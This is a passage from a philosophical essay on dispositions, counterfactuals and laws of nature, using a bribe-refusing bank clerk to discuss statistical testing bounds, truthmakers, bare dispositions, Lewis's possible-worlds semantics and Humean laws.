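The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 refusals the exact bound is 0.99 per cent, and 3/*n* gives 1 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications in samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed a new operation 60 times without a death can rule out only death rates above about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

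The bound means that if the clerk's rate were above 1 per cent, so clean a record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that her rate is below 1 per cent, because that also depends on what we knew beforehand. Suppose 99 per cent of clerks accept each offer with a probability of 1 per cent, and the rest accept none. After 300 refusals, there is still about an 83 per cent chance that she is one of the clerks who sometimes accept. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* discusses versions of the rule that take such prior information into account.

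The offers count as separate trials only if the clerk's responses to them are independent. If she decides each morning whether to take bribes that day, then 300 offers spread over ten days amount to only ten trials, and she could still be corrupt on as many as 26 per cent of days.

The offers must also come from the situations that matter. Three hundred refusals of £50 are little evidence about £50,000. On the faulty keypad, random codes produce a green light once in a million tries, but a thief who knows the code gets one every time. Both rates are correct because they cover different ranges of inputs. A rate therefore describes an agent over a range of situations, and we can't infer from it what the agent would do in any one of them. If a certain family makes one offer in a hundred, a clerk who accepts all of that family's offers and no others has the same rate as a clerk who has a 1 per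 cent chance of accepting any offer.

Finally, the agent must not change, either with time or because of the tests themselves. Goodman's riddle applies here again. No investigator can sample today from the offers that people will make in 2031, so today's sample supports a prediction about 2031 only if we assume that the agent will be the same in the relevant respects.

### Failure rates too low to measure

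A bound of 1 per cent might be good enough for a bank, but designers of aircraft controls need far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that only just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours on average, so testing one copy until it first fails would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as much testing, with no failures.

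Software can be given a failure rate because its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, and some of those inputs trigger a fault that was there all along. Butler and Finelli observe that the software itself doesn't wear out and is, in a sense, simply correct or incorrect. Their calculation assumes that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it varies, they argue, testers need even more data.

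They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six faults cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. But if the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

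The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, run all three, and take the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will very rarely fail on the same input. However, people tend to find the same problems hard. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that a century of testing could easily miss a rate of shared failures a thousand times higher than independence predicts. So testers can't establish independence without doing as much testing as the shortcut was supposed to save.

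Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), using probabilities to represent what a tester should believe. Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the tester initially treated all failure rates as equally likely. The chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the tester should therefore give the program only a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failing. Testers can be more confident than this if they started with good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but much of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

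These arguments allow some exceptions. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though this is unlikely to be practical in all. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. The clerk also receives few offers, but nobody can test her that quickly.

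## From the late 1950s: the demand for an underlying basis

Testers who run out of time usually assume there was more to find out about how the agent would behave. In the late 1950s C. B. Martin, then a lecturer at the University of Adelaide, began asking other philosophers what that could be. He first asked phenomenalists, who hold that physical objects consist of sense impressions.

Phenomenalists had trouble with objects that nobody is perceiving. Armstrong recalls in *Truth and Truthmakers* that they generally followed John Stuart Mill, for whom a physical object was a "permanent possibility of sensation". On this view, to say that there is a desk in a locked and empty office is to say that anyone who went in would have impressions of a desk. Martin asked what makes that counterfactual true. Most people would point to the desk, but phenomenalists can't, because they have already used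 the counterfactual to explain what the desk is. They can appeal only to impressions that people actually have, and nobody is having any in the office.

The problem is worse for a universe without minds. Such a universe seems possible, but it would contain no impressions, so phenomenalists would have to call it empty. Armstrong thought this objection powerful but not conclusive. A follower of George Berkeley might welcome the result, since Berkeley thought that the world has its original in the mind of God.

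### A belief never acted on

Armstrong then asked Martin's question about Ryle, who treated beliefs as dispositions and statements about dispositions as tickets for inference. Suppose the clerk believes that the bank's back door sticks in wet weather. She always leaves by the front, never mentions the door, and dies without having acted on her belief. This did not worry Ryle, since a disposition need never show itself. Armstrong's objection goes roughly as follows:

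1. The clerk believed that the back door sticks in wet weather, although nothing she ever did showed it.
2. If beliefs are dispositions, then it is true that she would have behaved in certain ways in certain circumstances. For example, she would have pulled hard at the door if she had needed to leave that way in the rain.
3. Every truth has a truthmaker, so something in the world makes this one true. (This is the truthmaker premise.)
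4. Her actual behavior is not the truthmaker, because someone without the belief could have behaved in exactly the same way.
5. The truthmaker is therefore an inner state of hers, which would have shown itself in suitable circumstances.

Armstrong admits that he has no direct argument for the premise in step 3. He hopes that realists will find it attractive, and treats it as a hypothesis to test by looking for a plausible truthmaker for each kind of truth. The objection to Ryle requires only the weaker premise that truths about what people would do have truthmakers.

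Step 5 is also open to doubt, because the earlier steps show at most that something besides her behavior makes the counterfactual true. That thing could lie partly outside her. Armstrong says only that we will "very likely" look for an inner state.

Daly (2000), in *Properties as Truthmakers*, defends Ryle against the whole argument. One defense is that an inference ticket is neither true nor false, so a principle about truths doesn't apply to it. Another is that Ryle could have accepted dispositions as real properties and made the clerk's disposition the truthmaker. Phenomenalists could likewise appeal to dispositions to produce sense impressions.

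The first defense only postpones the question, because even if the ticket expresses no truth, we can still ask what would make it good in one possible history and bad in another when nobody offers the clerk a bribe in either. Daly proposes a principle that covers this case: what is true, or what deserves our assent, can't differ unless there is a difference in what exists or in what properties things have. This is weaker than the premise that every truth has a truthmaker, because it doesn't require a particular thing to make each truth true. But it implies that the two histories differ in some further way, which Ryle never specified.

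### The state and the laws

For Armstrong, the inner state is categorical and yields behavior only in combination with the laws of nature. The clerk's belief about the door might be a pattern of connections in her brain. Given the laws, this pattern would have led her to pull hard if it had been raining and she had wanted to get out, but not to pull at all if she had wanted to stay inside. So the truthmaker for the counterfactual has to include what she wants as well as what she believes.

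The truthmaker also has to include the laws, since Armstrong requires a truthmaker to guarantee that the claim is true, and the pattern alone doesn't guarantee that the clerk would pull. He therefore counts laws as part of the world and not just as true statements about it. So the clerk's intrinsic state is only part of what makes it true that she would pull, even if no one and nothing else in the building matters. Martin disagreed, because he thought that the state has powers as well as a categorical side, and that these powers play the role Armstrong gave to laws.

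Armstrong also held that the disposition *is* the categorical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions identifies several arguments for this in his work. People already talk this way when they say that brittleness has turned out to be a certain molecular pattern. The identity also means we need to believe in only one kind of property instead of two. And it removes a mystery, because an irreducible disposition would somehow point to an event that may never happen, much as a thought can be about something that doesn't exist.

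Armstrong's most direct argument starts by defining brittleness as whatever property makes brittle things break as they do. If physicists discover that a certain molecular structure does this in glass, then brittleness in glass is that structure. Armstrong accepted that another property could have played the same role, in which case brittleness would have been that property.

### Three theses about dispositions

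In *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson agreed with Armstrong that every disposition has a causal basis, but denied that the disposition is identical with its basis. They also argued that the disposition itself does no causal work.

They argue for the first thesis by imagining that someone knocks a fragile glass in a deterministic world. It is determined either that the glass breaks or that it doesn't. If it doesn't, the glass wasn't fragile after all. If it does, then something was causally sufficient for the breaking, and the causal basis is whatever the glass contributed to this. They give a separate argument to cover worlds in which causes only make their effects likely.

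McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, points out several gaps in this argument. Determinism implies that earlier conditions and the laws fix what happens, but not that every event has a cause. Even if the breaking had a sufficient cause, that cause might have been entirely outside the glass. Determinism likewise guarantees that something settles whether the clerk refuses, but it could be the guard at the door. And if the glass did contribute something, that might have been just its fragility. The argument therefore needs the second thesis to show that there is always some *other* property behind a disposition.

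The second thesis rests mainly on the fact that the same disposition can have different bases in different things. If fragility were identical with each of its bases, the bases would be identical with one another, and they are not. The same argument applies to honesty, which has one basis in a clerk who refuses from conviction and another in a clerk who refuses from fear of the auditors. Prior concluded that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some property that would produce the response. The two clerks share this second-order property but have it because of different first-order properties.

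If both clerks refused the same 300 offers in tests, we would have good evidence that each has *some* basis for refusing, but the two might behave differently once the bank dismissed its auditors.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson also attack Armstrong's claim that brittleness could have been a different property. They borrow Saul Kripke's idea that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation. If "brittleness" and the name of some molecular structure both work this way and refer to the same property, then that property could not have failed to be brittleness. But Armstrong conceded that it could have. A defender of Armstrong might answer that "brittleness" works more like "the manager of the bank", which refers to whoever has the job. But then the two clerks may have no property in common that we could call honesty, only a word that applies to both.

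Stephen Mumford (1998) proposed a compromise in which honesty in general is not identical to any type of brain state, but this clerk's honesty is identical to this clerk's brain state. Prior had already objected that it is unclear how a single instance could belong to two different properties.

### Do traits explain anything?

According to the argument for the third thesis, when someone knocks a fragile glass, the basis and the knock are enough to cause it to break, so no other property of the glass is a cause. By the second thesis, fragility is one of these other properties, so it isn't a cause either. By the same reasoning, the clerk's honesty never causes her to refuse a bribe, because her brain state and the offer are enough to cause the refusal.

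Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the view. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile and that the clerk refused because she is honest, and these seem to be good explanations. But if the third thesis is true, character traits appear to explain nothing.

Prior and her colleagues could reply that an explanation can be informative without naming a cause. We learn from "She refused because she is honest" that her refusal came from some lasting state of hers and not from mishearing the offer. But this explanation gives us little information. Molière mocked a doctor who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", and anyone who wants to know *why* the clerk refuses will want to hear about conviction or fear.

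McKitrick responds more directly, by denying that a sufficient cause rules out other properties as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Jonathan Schaffer's in which a large round rock breaks a window. Either half would have been enough to break it, but we don't conclude that one of the halves did nothing. If effects often have more than one sufficient cause, then a disposition and its basis could both cause the response. The comparison is not perfect, because each half of the rock adds its own mass to the collision, and it is harder to say what the second-order property adds to the basis.

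Mumford's compromise seems to offer an easier solution. If this clerk's honesty just is her brain state, then it causes whatever her brain state causes. McKitrick adapts an example from Stephen Yablo to show what is wrong with this kind of solution. A package weighing 21 pounds sets off a scale that detects anything over 20 pounds. Suppose its weighing over 20 pounds is the same property instance as its weighing 21 pounds, and so also sets off the scale. Then its weighing *less than 30* pounds should be the same instance too. But it seems absurd to say that the package set off the scale by weighing less than 30 pounds.

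### Mellor's triangle

The demand for a categorical basis assumes that we can tell categorical properties from dispositions. Traditionally, a property counted as a disposition if ascribing it to something entailed a counterfactual about that thing, and as categorical if not. In "In Defence of Dispositions" (1974), D. H. Mellor argued that even triangularity is not categorical by this test, because if a thing is triangular, anyone who counted its corners correctly would get three. He wanted to defend dispositions such as fragility, and if shapes also imply counterfactuals, then implying them is hardly a reason to distrust a property.

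Prior replied that "correctly" is ambiguous. If it means that the counter gets the right answer, then Mellor's conditional is true but circular. If it means that the counter uses the right method, then the conditional can be false, because there could be a world whose laws are so odd that carefully counting a triangle's corners always gives five. Mellor answered that he meant the method and that his conditional is still true.

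According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mumford thought both sides had missed the important difference, which is that even if every property entails some counterfactual, the connection is part of the concept only for dispositions. Sungho Choi (2005) denied that triangularity entails Mellor's counterfactual. He imagined a triangle whose internal nature would turn it into a rectangle as soon as anyone began to count its corners. The count would give four, even though the thing is triangular now. Choi thinks nothing similar is possible for dispositions. In his view, a glass that would toughen itself whenever anyone struck it isn't fragile, though several philosophers disagree with him about the glass. C. B. Martin and John Heil concluded from the dispute that every intrinsic property is both dispositional and categorical.

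Even if there is a clear distinction, the bases scientists discover may not be categorical. Molecular bonding is the usual example of a basis for fragility, but McKitrick quotes Armstrong's own remark that to talk of bonding is to talk about the dispositions of bonded things. The clerk's brain raises the same problem. A diagram of its connections may look like a description of shape, but it helps to predict her behavior only if we also know how each cell responds to signals from the others. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson can accept this, because their definition allows one disposition to be the basis of another. Armstrong has to hold that there is something categorical at a deeper level.

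### Dispositions without a basis

McKitrick argues that a disposition can be "bare", meaning that it has no distinct causal basis. In that case, no property separate from the disposition causes the object's response, though the disposition itself might.

In support, she imagines a nearly complete list of an object's properties and their effects. The object reliably responds in a certain way under certain conditions, but nothing on the list explains why. It would be strange to deny that the object is disposed to respond this way, so the concept of a disposition does not seem to require a basis. Electrons may be real examples, because they have no known parts that could explain why they repel one another. Some philosophers later based a general theory of powers on such cases. The clerk's honesty is much less likely to lack a basis, since nobody doubts that her brain helps explain it.

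Armstrong had argued in 1968 that we are not entitled to believe a disposition persists unless it has a categorical basis. Suppose a rubber band has stretched every time anyone pulled it and is now lying in a drawer. We believe it is still elastic. Armstrong thought this belief is justified only if the band's elasticity is tied to its categorical state, which we assume has not changed. Otherwise, for all we know, the band could lose and regain its elasticity whenever we look away. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Mellor replied that this is only the ordinary problem of induction. If we may assume that the band keeps its shape in the drawer, we may also assume that it keeps its elasticity. The same reasoning applies to the clerk's honesty between one offer and the next.

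J. L. Mackie imagined a more radical case, in which two glasses are alike in all their intrinsic features, but when someone knocks each of them equally hard, one breaks and the other doesn't. The same would have happened at any earlier time. Mackie concluded that the first glass could have a disposition that does not depend on any of its other properties.

Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, replies that the first glass could still have a basis. If the case is possible, there could be a law of nature under which that particular glass breaks when knocked if it has a certain structure. The second glass has the same structure, but no such law applies to it. On this view, every disposition can still have an intrinsic basis, but exact duplicates under the same laws can have different dispositions. To infer that such duplicates must have the same dispositions from the claim that every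 disposition has an intrinsic basis, we also have to assume that laws of nature don't single out individuals.

In another of Mackie's cases, the glasses behave differently because they were made by different methods, although this has left no trace in either. Hoffman answers that both glasses have the same disposition, to break *when struck if made by a certain method*, but only one was made that way. Now suppose that the clerk's upbringing could affect her answer today without having left any trace in her. She and a duplicate assembled this morning would share all their dispositions, in Hoffman's sense, but she might refuse a bribe that the duplicate would accept. Few people believe that the past works like this, but the thesis that her present state settles what she would do requires that it doesn't. Finding a basis for each of her dispositions would not be enough to prove the thesis.

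### The truthmaker argument again

Martin's question seems to cause trouble for bare dispositions too. If a sugar cube is soluble but has no further property that would make it dissolve, what makes it true that it would dissolve in tea? McKitrick answers that its solubility does. The principle that something in the world makes each truth true rules out this answer only if it includes an account of what counts as being in the world.

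Ryle could have given the same answer about the clerk's belief. McDaniel, in *On Armstrong's Difficulties with Adequate Truthmaking Restrictions*, asks whether Armstrong has any principled way to rule it out. Armstrong could insist that truthmakers involve only categorical properties. McDaniel argues that this would also rule out the necessitation relation that Armstrong thinks holds between a truthmaker and a truth, because he can't explain that relation in categorical terms. Armstrong could instead insist on properties that make a difference to how a thing is in itself, but a bare solubility would make such a difference to the sugar cube. The point about necessitation only affects people who accept Armstrong's account of truthmaking. Others could still demand categorical truthmakers, but they would need a reason that the truthmaker principle doesn't supply.

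Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar (1998) tried to supply one using the idea that a counterfactual is true if its outcome occurs in the possible world most similar to ours in which the supposition holds. If the cube is soluble, a world in which it goes into the tea and dissolves must be more similar to ours than one in which it goes in and stays whole. But if its solubility is bare, no categorical feature of the three worlds makes this so, and Smith and Stoljar find such "bare similarity" unacceptable. McKitrick replies that the world in which the cube dissolves resembles ours because the cube is soluble in both. Her critics can reject this only by assuming that dispositions don't count as respects of similarity, which is close to assuming that there are no bare dispositions.

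One can also give up the premise that every truth has a truthmaker. Daly discusses David Lewis's example that there are no penguins in the Arctic. It is hard to say what thing makes this true. Armstrong proposed a special fact that certain creatures are *all* the creatures there, and Martin proposed an absence of penguins. Lewis preferred to say that such truths don't need truthmakers. If he is right, perhaps "she would refuse" doesn't need one either.

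However, the truth that there are no penguins in the Arctic satisfies the weaker principle that what is true can't vary unless something else does. If it had been false, there would have been a penguin there. A brute counterfactual truth about the clerk would not satisfy even this principle, because it could have been false while her brain, her powers, her past, her surroundings and the laws of nature all stayed the same. Lewis accepted the weaker principle, so he could do without a truthmaker for the absence of penguins and still insist that something about the world settles what the clerk would do.

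## From 1968: possible worlds and Humean laws

Goodman could not say, without circular reasoning, which facts to hold fixed when we imagine that someone has struck a match. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis approached the problem through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. In one world Caesar never crosses the Rubicon, and in another a stranger offers the clerk a bribe at noon today.

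*A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1968) starts from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Stalnaker developed a suggestion of Frank Ramsey's and proposed that we hypothetically add the "if" part to our beliefs, adjust the others just enough to stay consistent, and see whether we now believe the "then" part. He turned this into an account of truth by replacing the set of beliefs with a possible world. "If *A* were so, *C* would be so" is true when *C* is true in the world that makes *A* true and otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. In symbols, a selection function *f* picks a world *f*(*A*, *w*) for each supposition *A* and starting world *w*, and the conditional is true at *w* if and only if *C* is true at *f*(*A*, *w*).

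On Stalnaker's view, events in another world can make a claim about the actual clerk true, odd as that may seem, because facts about her determine which world we should look at, and so what she does in it. He gave the example of wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The world he has in mind has the same boss and the same history as ours up to yesterday, so he can learn about it by watching how the boss responds to someone else's request, or by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in.

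But Stalnaker also gave the boss in that world "the same dispositions and habits". If the clerk's honesty *is* the fact that she would refuse a bribe, we can't use it to select the world, for the same reason that Goodman couldn't hold it fixed. To avoid the circle, we need a standard of closeness between worlds that doesn't mention dispositions or counterfactuals, and Lewis later proposed one.

### Ties and longer suppositions

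In a 1973 essay reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis objected to Stalnaker's assumption that one world is always closest. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility may be closer than the other. Lewis first considered requiring the consequent to be true in all the closest worlds where the antecedent is true. On this rule, it is false that both would have been French and false that both would have been Italian, but true that they would have been one or the other. Stalnaker's original theory instead implies conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if A, it would be that C" or "if A, it would be that not C" is true.

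Sometimes there may not even be a closest world. If Lewis were over seven feet tall, how tall would he be? For any world in which he is slightly over seven feet, there seems to be a closer one in which the excess is half as much. His final version therefore makes the conditional true when some world in which A and C are both true is closer than any world in which A is true and C is false. (He also counted it as true when A is impossible.)

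Both theories explain Goodman's observation that adding to a supposition can turn a true conditional into a false one. In Stalnaker's example, a match would light if someone struck it, but not if someone had soaked it overnight and then struck it. The match is actually dry, so it is also dry in the closest worlds in which someone strikes it. The worlds in which it is soaked are further away, so what happens in them doesn't affect the simpler conditional.

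The same goes for the clerk who would refuse a bribe but might take one to ransom her son. Nobody has kidnapped him, so the closest worlds in which she is offered a bribe contain no kidnappers. If "she would refuse" meant that she refuses in *every* world within some fixed range where she is offered a bribe, it would follow that she refuses even in those where kidnappers are holding her son. Lewis concluded that the range has to vary with the supposition.

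### Four worlds with an offer

Kit Fine objected that Lewis's theory gives the wrong result when a small event would have large effects. Suppose that if President Nixon had pressed a certain button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. A world in which he presses it and the signal fails is much more like ours than one in which the missiles launch, so Lewis seems committed to saying that there would have been no holocaust. Similarly, suppose a clerk would accept a £50,000 bribe and the scandal would destroy the bank. A world in which some fluke makes her refuse is still more like ours than one in which she accepts, so the theory seems to imply that she would refuse.

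Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that the similarity relevant to counterfactuals need not be the kind that first comes to mind. He used clear cases such as Nixon's to work out what it must be. Assuming deterministic laws, he arrived at these priorities, with the most important first:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which the two worlds match exactly.
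3. Avoid even small, local violations of the actual laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

Lewis called these violations "miracles". They break the laws of our world but not those of the world where they happen, since he thought a law must at least have no exceptions.

To apply the ranking to the clerk, suppose that a stranger actually walks past the bank at 11:55 and nobody offers her anything. What would she have done if he had offered her £50,000 at noon? There are four main candidates for the closest world:

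- **World 1** matches ours exactly until 11:55, when a few extra neurons fire in the stranger's brain. He goes in and makes the offer. There are no more miracles, and the clerk responds as the actual laws require.
- **World 2** contains no miracles. But if two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and differ at any time, they are never exactly alike. World 2 therefore has a different past all the way back, and the clerk in it may have had a different upbringing.
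- **World 3** starts like World 1, but a second small miracle in the clerk's brain changes her answer.
- **World 4** also starts like World 1, but after the offer a vast miracle removes every trace of it, including memories, fingerprints and the light that escaped through the window. From then on, the world matches ours exactly.

World 1 is the closest. World 2 avoids a small miracle but loses the exact match with our past. In World 3, the second miracle gains at most approximate similarity, since the stranger's visit still leaves traces. World 4 matches our whole future, but only because of a large miracle. The clerk would therefore have done what she does in World 1, where she accepts if she is corrupt and refuses if she is honest.

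This standard refers only to particular facts and laws, so we can apply it without already knowing whether the clerk is honest. Her state matters because World 1 contains her brain exactly as it was at 11:55, and her brain then changes according to the laws. By noon it differs from her actual brain at that time, because in World 1 she has seen the stranger cross the room. Lewis accepted a short transition like this, since otherwise the stranger would have to get from the street to the counter instantly.

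However, the ranking allows the miracle to happen inside the clerk. If a few extra neurons fired in her brain, she might call out to the stranger and hint that she wanted money, and he might then offer some. Such worlds are excluded because the colleagues who say that she would refuse presumably don't mean to include them, not because of the size of the miracle.

### Reasoning back from the offer

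Suppose strangers offer bribes only to clerks who have a reputation for taking them. Someone might argue that if a stranger offered our clerk a bribe, she would have to have had such a reputation, and so she would accept. Lewis called this a back-tracking argument, because it reasons from an imagined event to what must have caused it. His example, borrowed from P. B. Downing, concerns Jim and Jack, who quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

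Lewis allowed that such reasoning is correct in some conversations, and noted that phrases like "would have to have been" encourage it. But people usually assume the past would have been the same. On this standard reading, Jim has somehow overcome his pride, and the stranger approaches the clerk despite her clean reputation.

The distinction also affects what tests can show. If real strangers choose clerks they have heard are corrupt, the clerks who receive offers will accept more often than other clerks would. An investigator can avoid this problem by sending undercover customers to clerks chosen at random. These customers' offers, like the miraculous one in World 1, don't depend on the clerk's reputation.

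Lewis thought the difference between past and future came from the way events leave traces, and he did not build it into his ranking. A small miracle is enough to make the stranger go into the bank, but removing all traces of his visit would take a large one. Dohrn (2020), in *Should Special Science Laws Be Written into the Semantics of Counterfactuals?*, discusses a counterexample from Adam Elga that relies on processes running backwards. Suppose a stranger did make an offer on Monday, and we ask what would have happened if he had kept quiet. We can take the state of our world a few minutes later, change it very slightly, and use the laws to work out what would have led up to it. The result is probably a bizarre past in which heat flows from cold things to hot ones and nobody makes an offer. That world joins ours through a small miracle and matches it exactly forever after, so it seems to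 do well on Lewis's ranking. Lewis suggested counting such oddities as a further kind of dissimilarity. Dohrn considers adding the laws of thermodynamics and other special sciences to the standard of similarity, and concludes that this fails but helps show the limits of Elga's example.

Other philosophers, as Jaag and Loew note in *Humean laws and (nested) counterfactuals* (2020), avoid miracles by keeping the laws completely fixed and accepting that, under determinism, the past would have been at least slightly different. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, argues that both options conflict with what seems true, which is that if you had chosen differently, the laws would not have been violated and the universe would not have started differently, at least when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of your choice. List (2022), in *Special-science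 counterfactuals*, also looks for an alternative to both, drawing on the special sciences. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, think the whole dispute ignores how much counterfactuals depend on context. For the clerk, it may not matter much how the stranger comes to enter the bank, as long as her brain is the same when he does.

### The mosaic and the best system

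The actual laws determine what happens in World 1 after the stranger enters, so a full account of what makes it true that the clerk would refuse also has to explain what laws are. Lewis's account of laws is part of a larger view he named Humean supervenience, after David Hume, whom he called a "denier of necessary connections". On this view, the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". The mosaic consists of points, the distances between them, and qualities such as mass or charge at each point, and any combination of these is possible. Everything else, including laws, counterfactuals and minds, depends on how the qualities are arranged.

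Lewis thought that Humean supervenience was true of our world but not of every possible world. He was willing to give it up if physics showed it was false, and mainly wanted to defend it against philosophical objections. He admitted that chance was the hardest thing to fit into it.

To pick out the laws, we can imagine all the systems of true statements that could describe the mosaic. A complete list of events would be very informative but far too complicated, while "Something exists" is simple but gives almost no information. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity with strength, meaning how much information it gives, and the laws are its generalizations. Sider, in *Accept no substitutes*, describes this as a competition but stresses that nobody has to hold it. A system's simplicity and strength don't depend on whether anyone has thought of it, so a law can hold long before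 scientists discover it.

Since simplicity depends on vocabulary, as Goodman's riddle showed, Lewis required the systems to use words for perfectly natural properties, which excludes "grue".

On this view, the pattern of events throughout the universe determines the laws by which the clerk's state and surroundings would lead to a refusal. This gives new significance to Lewis's claim that exact duplicates *under the same laws* have the same dispositions. Suppose an offer would set off a rare kind of particle collision that has never happened in the clerk's brain. Elsewhere in our world, the particles always scatter to the left after such collisions, as a law in the best system implies. Given that law, she would refuse. In another possible world, an exact duplicate of her works in an exact duplicate of her city, but everywhere else the particles scatter to the right. The best system for that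 world contains a different law, under which her duplicate would accept. Neither clerk ever receives an offer, and the only differences between the two worlds are far away.

### Why should distant events matter?

Many people will find this hard to believe. The clerk's colleagues say she would refuse because of what she is like, and collisions in another galaxy seem to have nothing to do with it.

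A Humean can reply that the distant collisions help to make something a law without influencing the clerk, much as other runners' times help to make one runner the record holder without affecting how fast she ran. The Humean can add that the clerk would still have refused if there had been no such collisions anywhere else, because we normally hold the actual laws fixed when a supposition is consistent with them. Supposing that the distant particles had scattered to the right is different, because that breaks an actual law. Even someone who rejects Lewis's view might then wonder whether the particles in her brain would have scattered to the right too.

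But if the laws are only regularities, why are we entitled to hold them fixed? In *Counterlegals and Necessary Laws*, Handfield illustrates one of Armstrong's objections with a seminar room in which every philosopher is wearing spectacles. It doesn't follow that if another philosopher were in the room, she would be wearing them too. Similarly, if every clerk who received an offer on Tuesday refused it, we can't infer that our clerk would have refused one on Tuesday.

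Humeans answer that these regularities are not laws. The one about spectacles covers a single room, so adding it would make the best system more complicated but hardly more informative. Laws are much more informative about a world, and Lewis thought that this was why they should count heavily when we compare worlds.

Jaag and Loew call this the "received Humean view" and discuss a problem for it that Marc Lange raised in 2009. Coulomb's law describes the electrical force between charged particles. Lange considers this conditional: if there had been nothing but a single electron, then if there had been more electrons, the force between any two of them would have obeyed Coulomb's law. This seems true. But a world with a single electron is so simple that its best system probably doesn't include Coulomb's law. If laws affect which worlds are closest only because they belong to a world's best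 system, then Coulomb's law doesn't affect which world with more electrons is closest to the single-electron world. The conditional therefore seems false on this view.

Lange's problem also threatens the Humean's reply about the distant collisions. If there had been no distant collisions, the best system might have contained no law about collisions. Starting from that world, we would have no reason to expect the collisions in the clerk's brain to lead to a refusal.

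Jaag and Loew respond by asking what counterfactuals are for. Nobody can account for every force in the universe when predicting a rock's path, so physicists work out how the rock would move if only the Earth were pulling on it. The result is usually close to what actually happens, but only if they apply the *actual* laws to the imagined situation. To check that they can ignore another object, they can then ask how the rock would move if that object were added to the simplified situation. This is a conditional within a conditional, like Lange's, and it too is useful only if they keep the actual laws. The colleagues do something similar when they predict the clerk's behavior while ignoring nearly everything outside the bank.

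Eagle (2022), in *Humean Laws*, thinks Humeans don't need this argument. He compares Lange's case to an old riddle about how many legs a sheep has if you call its tail a leg. The answer is four, because we still use "leg" in our own sense when we describe what would happen if people used it differently. Similarly, the laws of our world set our standards of closeness, and we keep using those standards when we imagine a world with one electron.

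Both replies give the verdict Humeans want. But they also imply that events in *our* universe make it right to say that the clerk would still have been disposed to refuse a bribe if she had been alone in an otherwise empty universe. This will probably not satisfy anyone who thinks that her honesty depends on her alone.

### Can a summary explain?

Another objection is that Humean laws can't explain what people do. Suppose the clerk receives an offer and refuses it. Her refusal is part of the mosaic, so it helps make the laws what they are. But the laws are also supposed to help explain why she refused, so her refusal seems to help explain itself.

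*Transitivity and Humeanism about Laws* (Jandrić and Jovanović Kozlowski 2023) traces this charge of circularity to Armstrong and Tim Maudlin. Barry Loewer replied that the charge confuses two kinds of explanation. On his view, events explain laws metaphysically, by making them laws, whereas laws explain events scientifically. His *Humean Laws and Explanation* (2019) argues that laws can explain events by fitting them into a system, without governing them. Lange objected that the two kinds of explanation can be linked. He proposed that if one fact helps to explain another scientifically, then whatever makes the first fact obtain also helps to explain the second scientifically. If he is right, events would still help to explain themselves, which is circular.

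The circularity is less of a problem for claims about what someone would do. If the clerk never receives an offer, the mosaic contains no refusal of hers that could help to explain itself. But the earlier worry remains that everything else in the mosaic seems to be the wrong sort of thing to settle how she would answer.

### Armstrong's alternative

For Armstrong, a law is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share, rather than a regularity. A law relating the universals *F* and *G* says that *F* necessitates *G*, which he wrote as *N*(*F*, *G*). Because of this relation, everything that is *F* is also *G*. The relation could have failed to hold, so Armstrong agreed with Lewis that duplicates of the clerk could act differently under different laws. But he thought that two worlds could contain exactly the same events and still have different laws, so what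 the clerk would do could differ between them.

This seems to give counterfactuals a firmer basis than a summary of events. But Lewis asked what prevents *N*(*F*, *G*) from holding while some *F*s are not *G*s. Calling the relation "necessitation" doesn't answer him, because it assumes that the relation deserves the name. Ismael (2023), in *Humean Disillusion*, adds that empiricists like Lewis worried about how we could know such laws, because rival accounts separated laws from the local facts that are our evidence for them.

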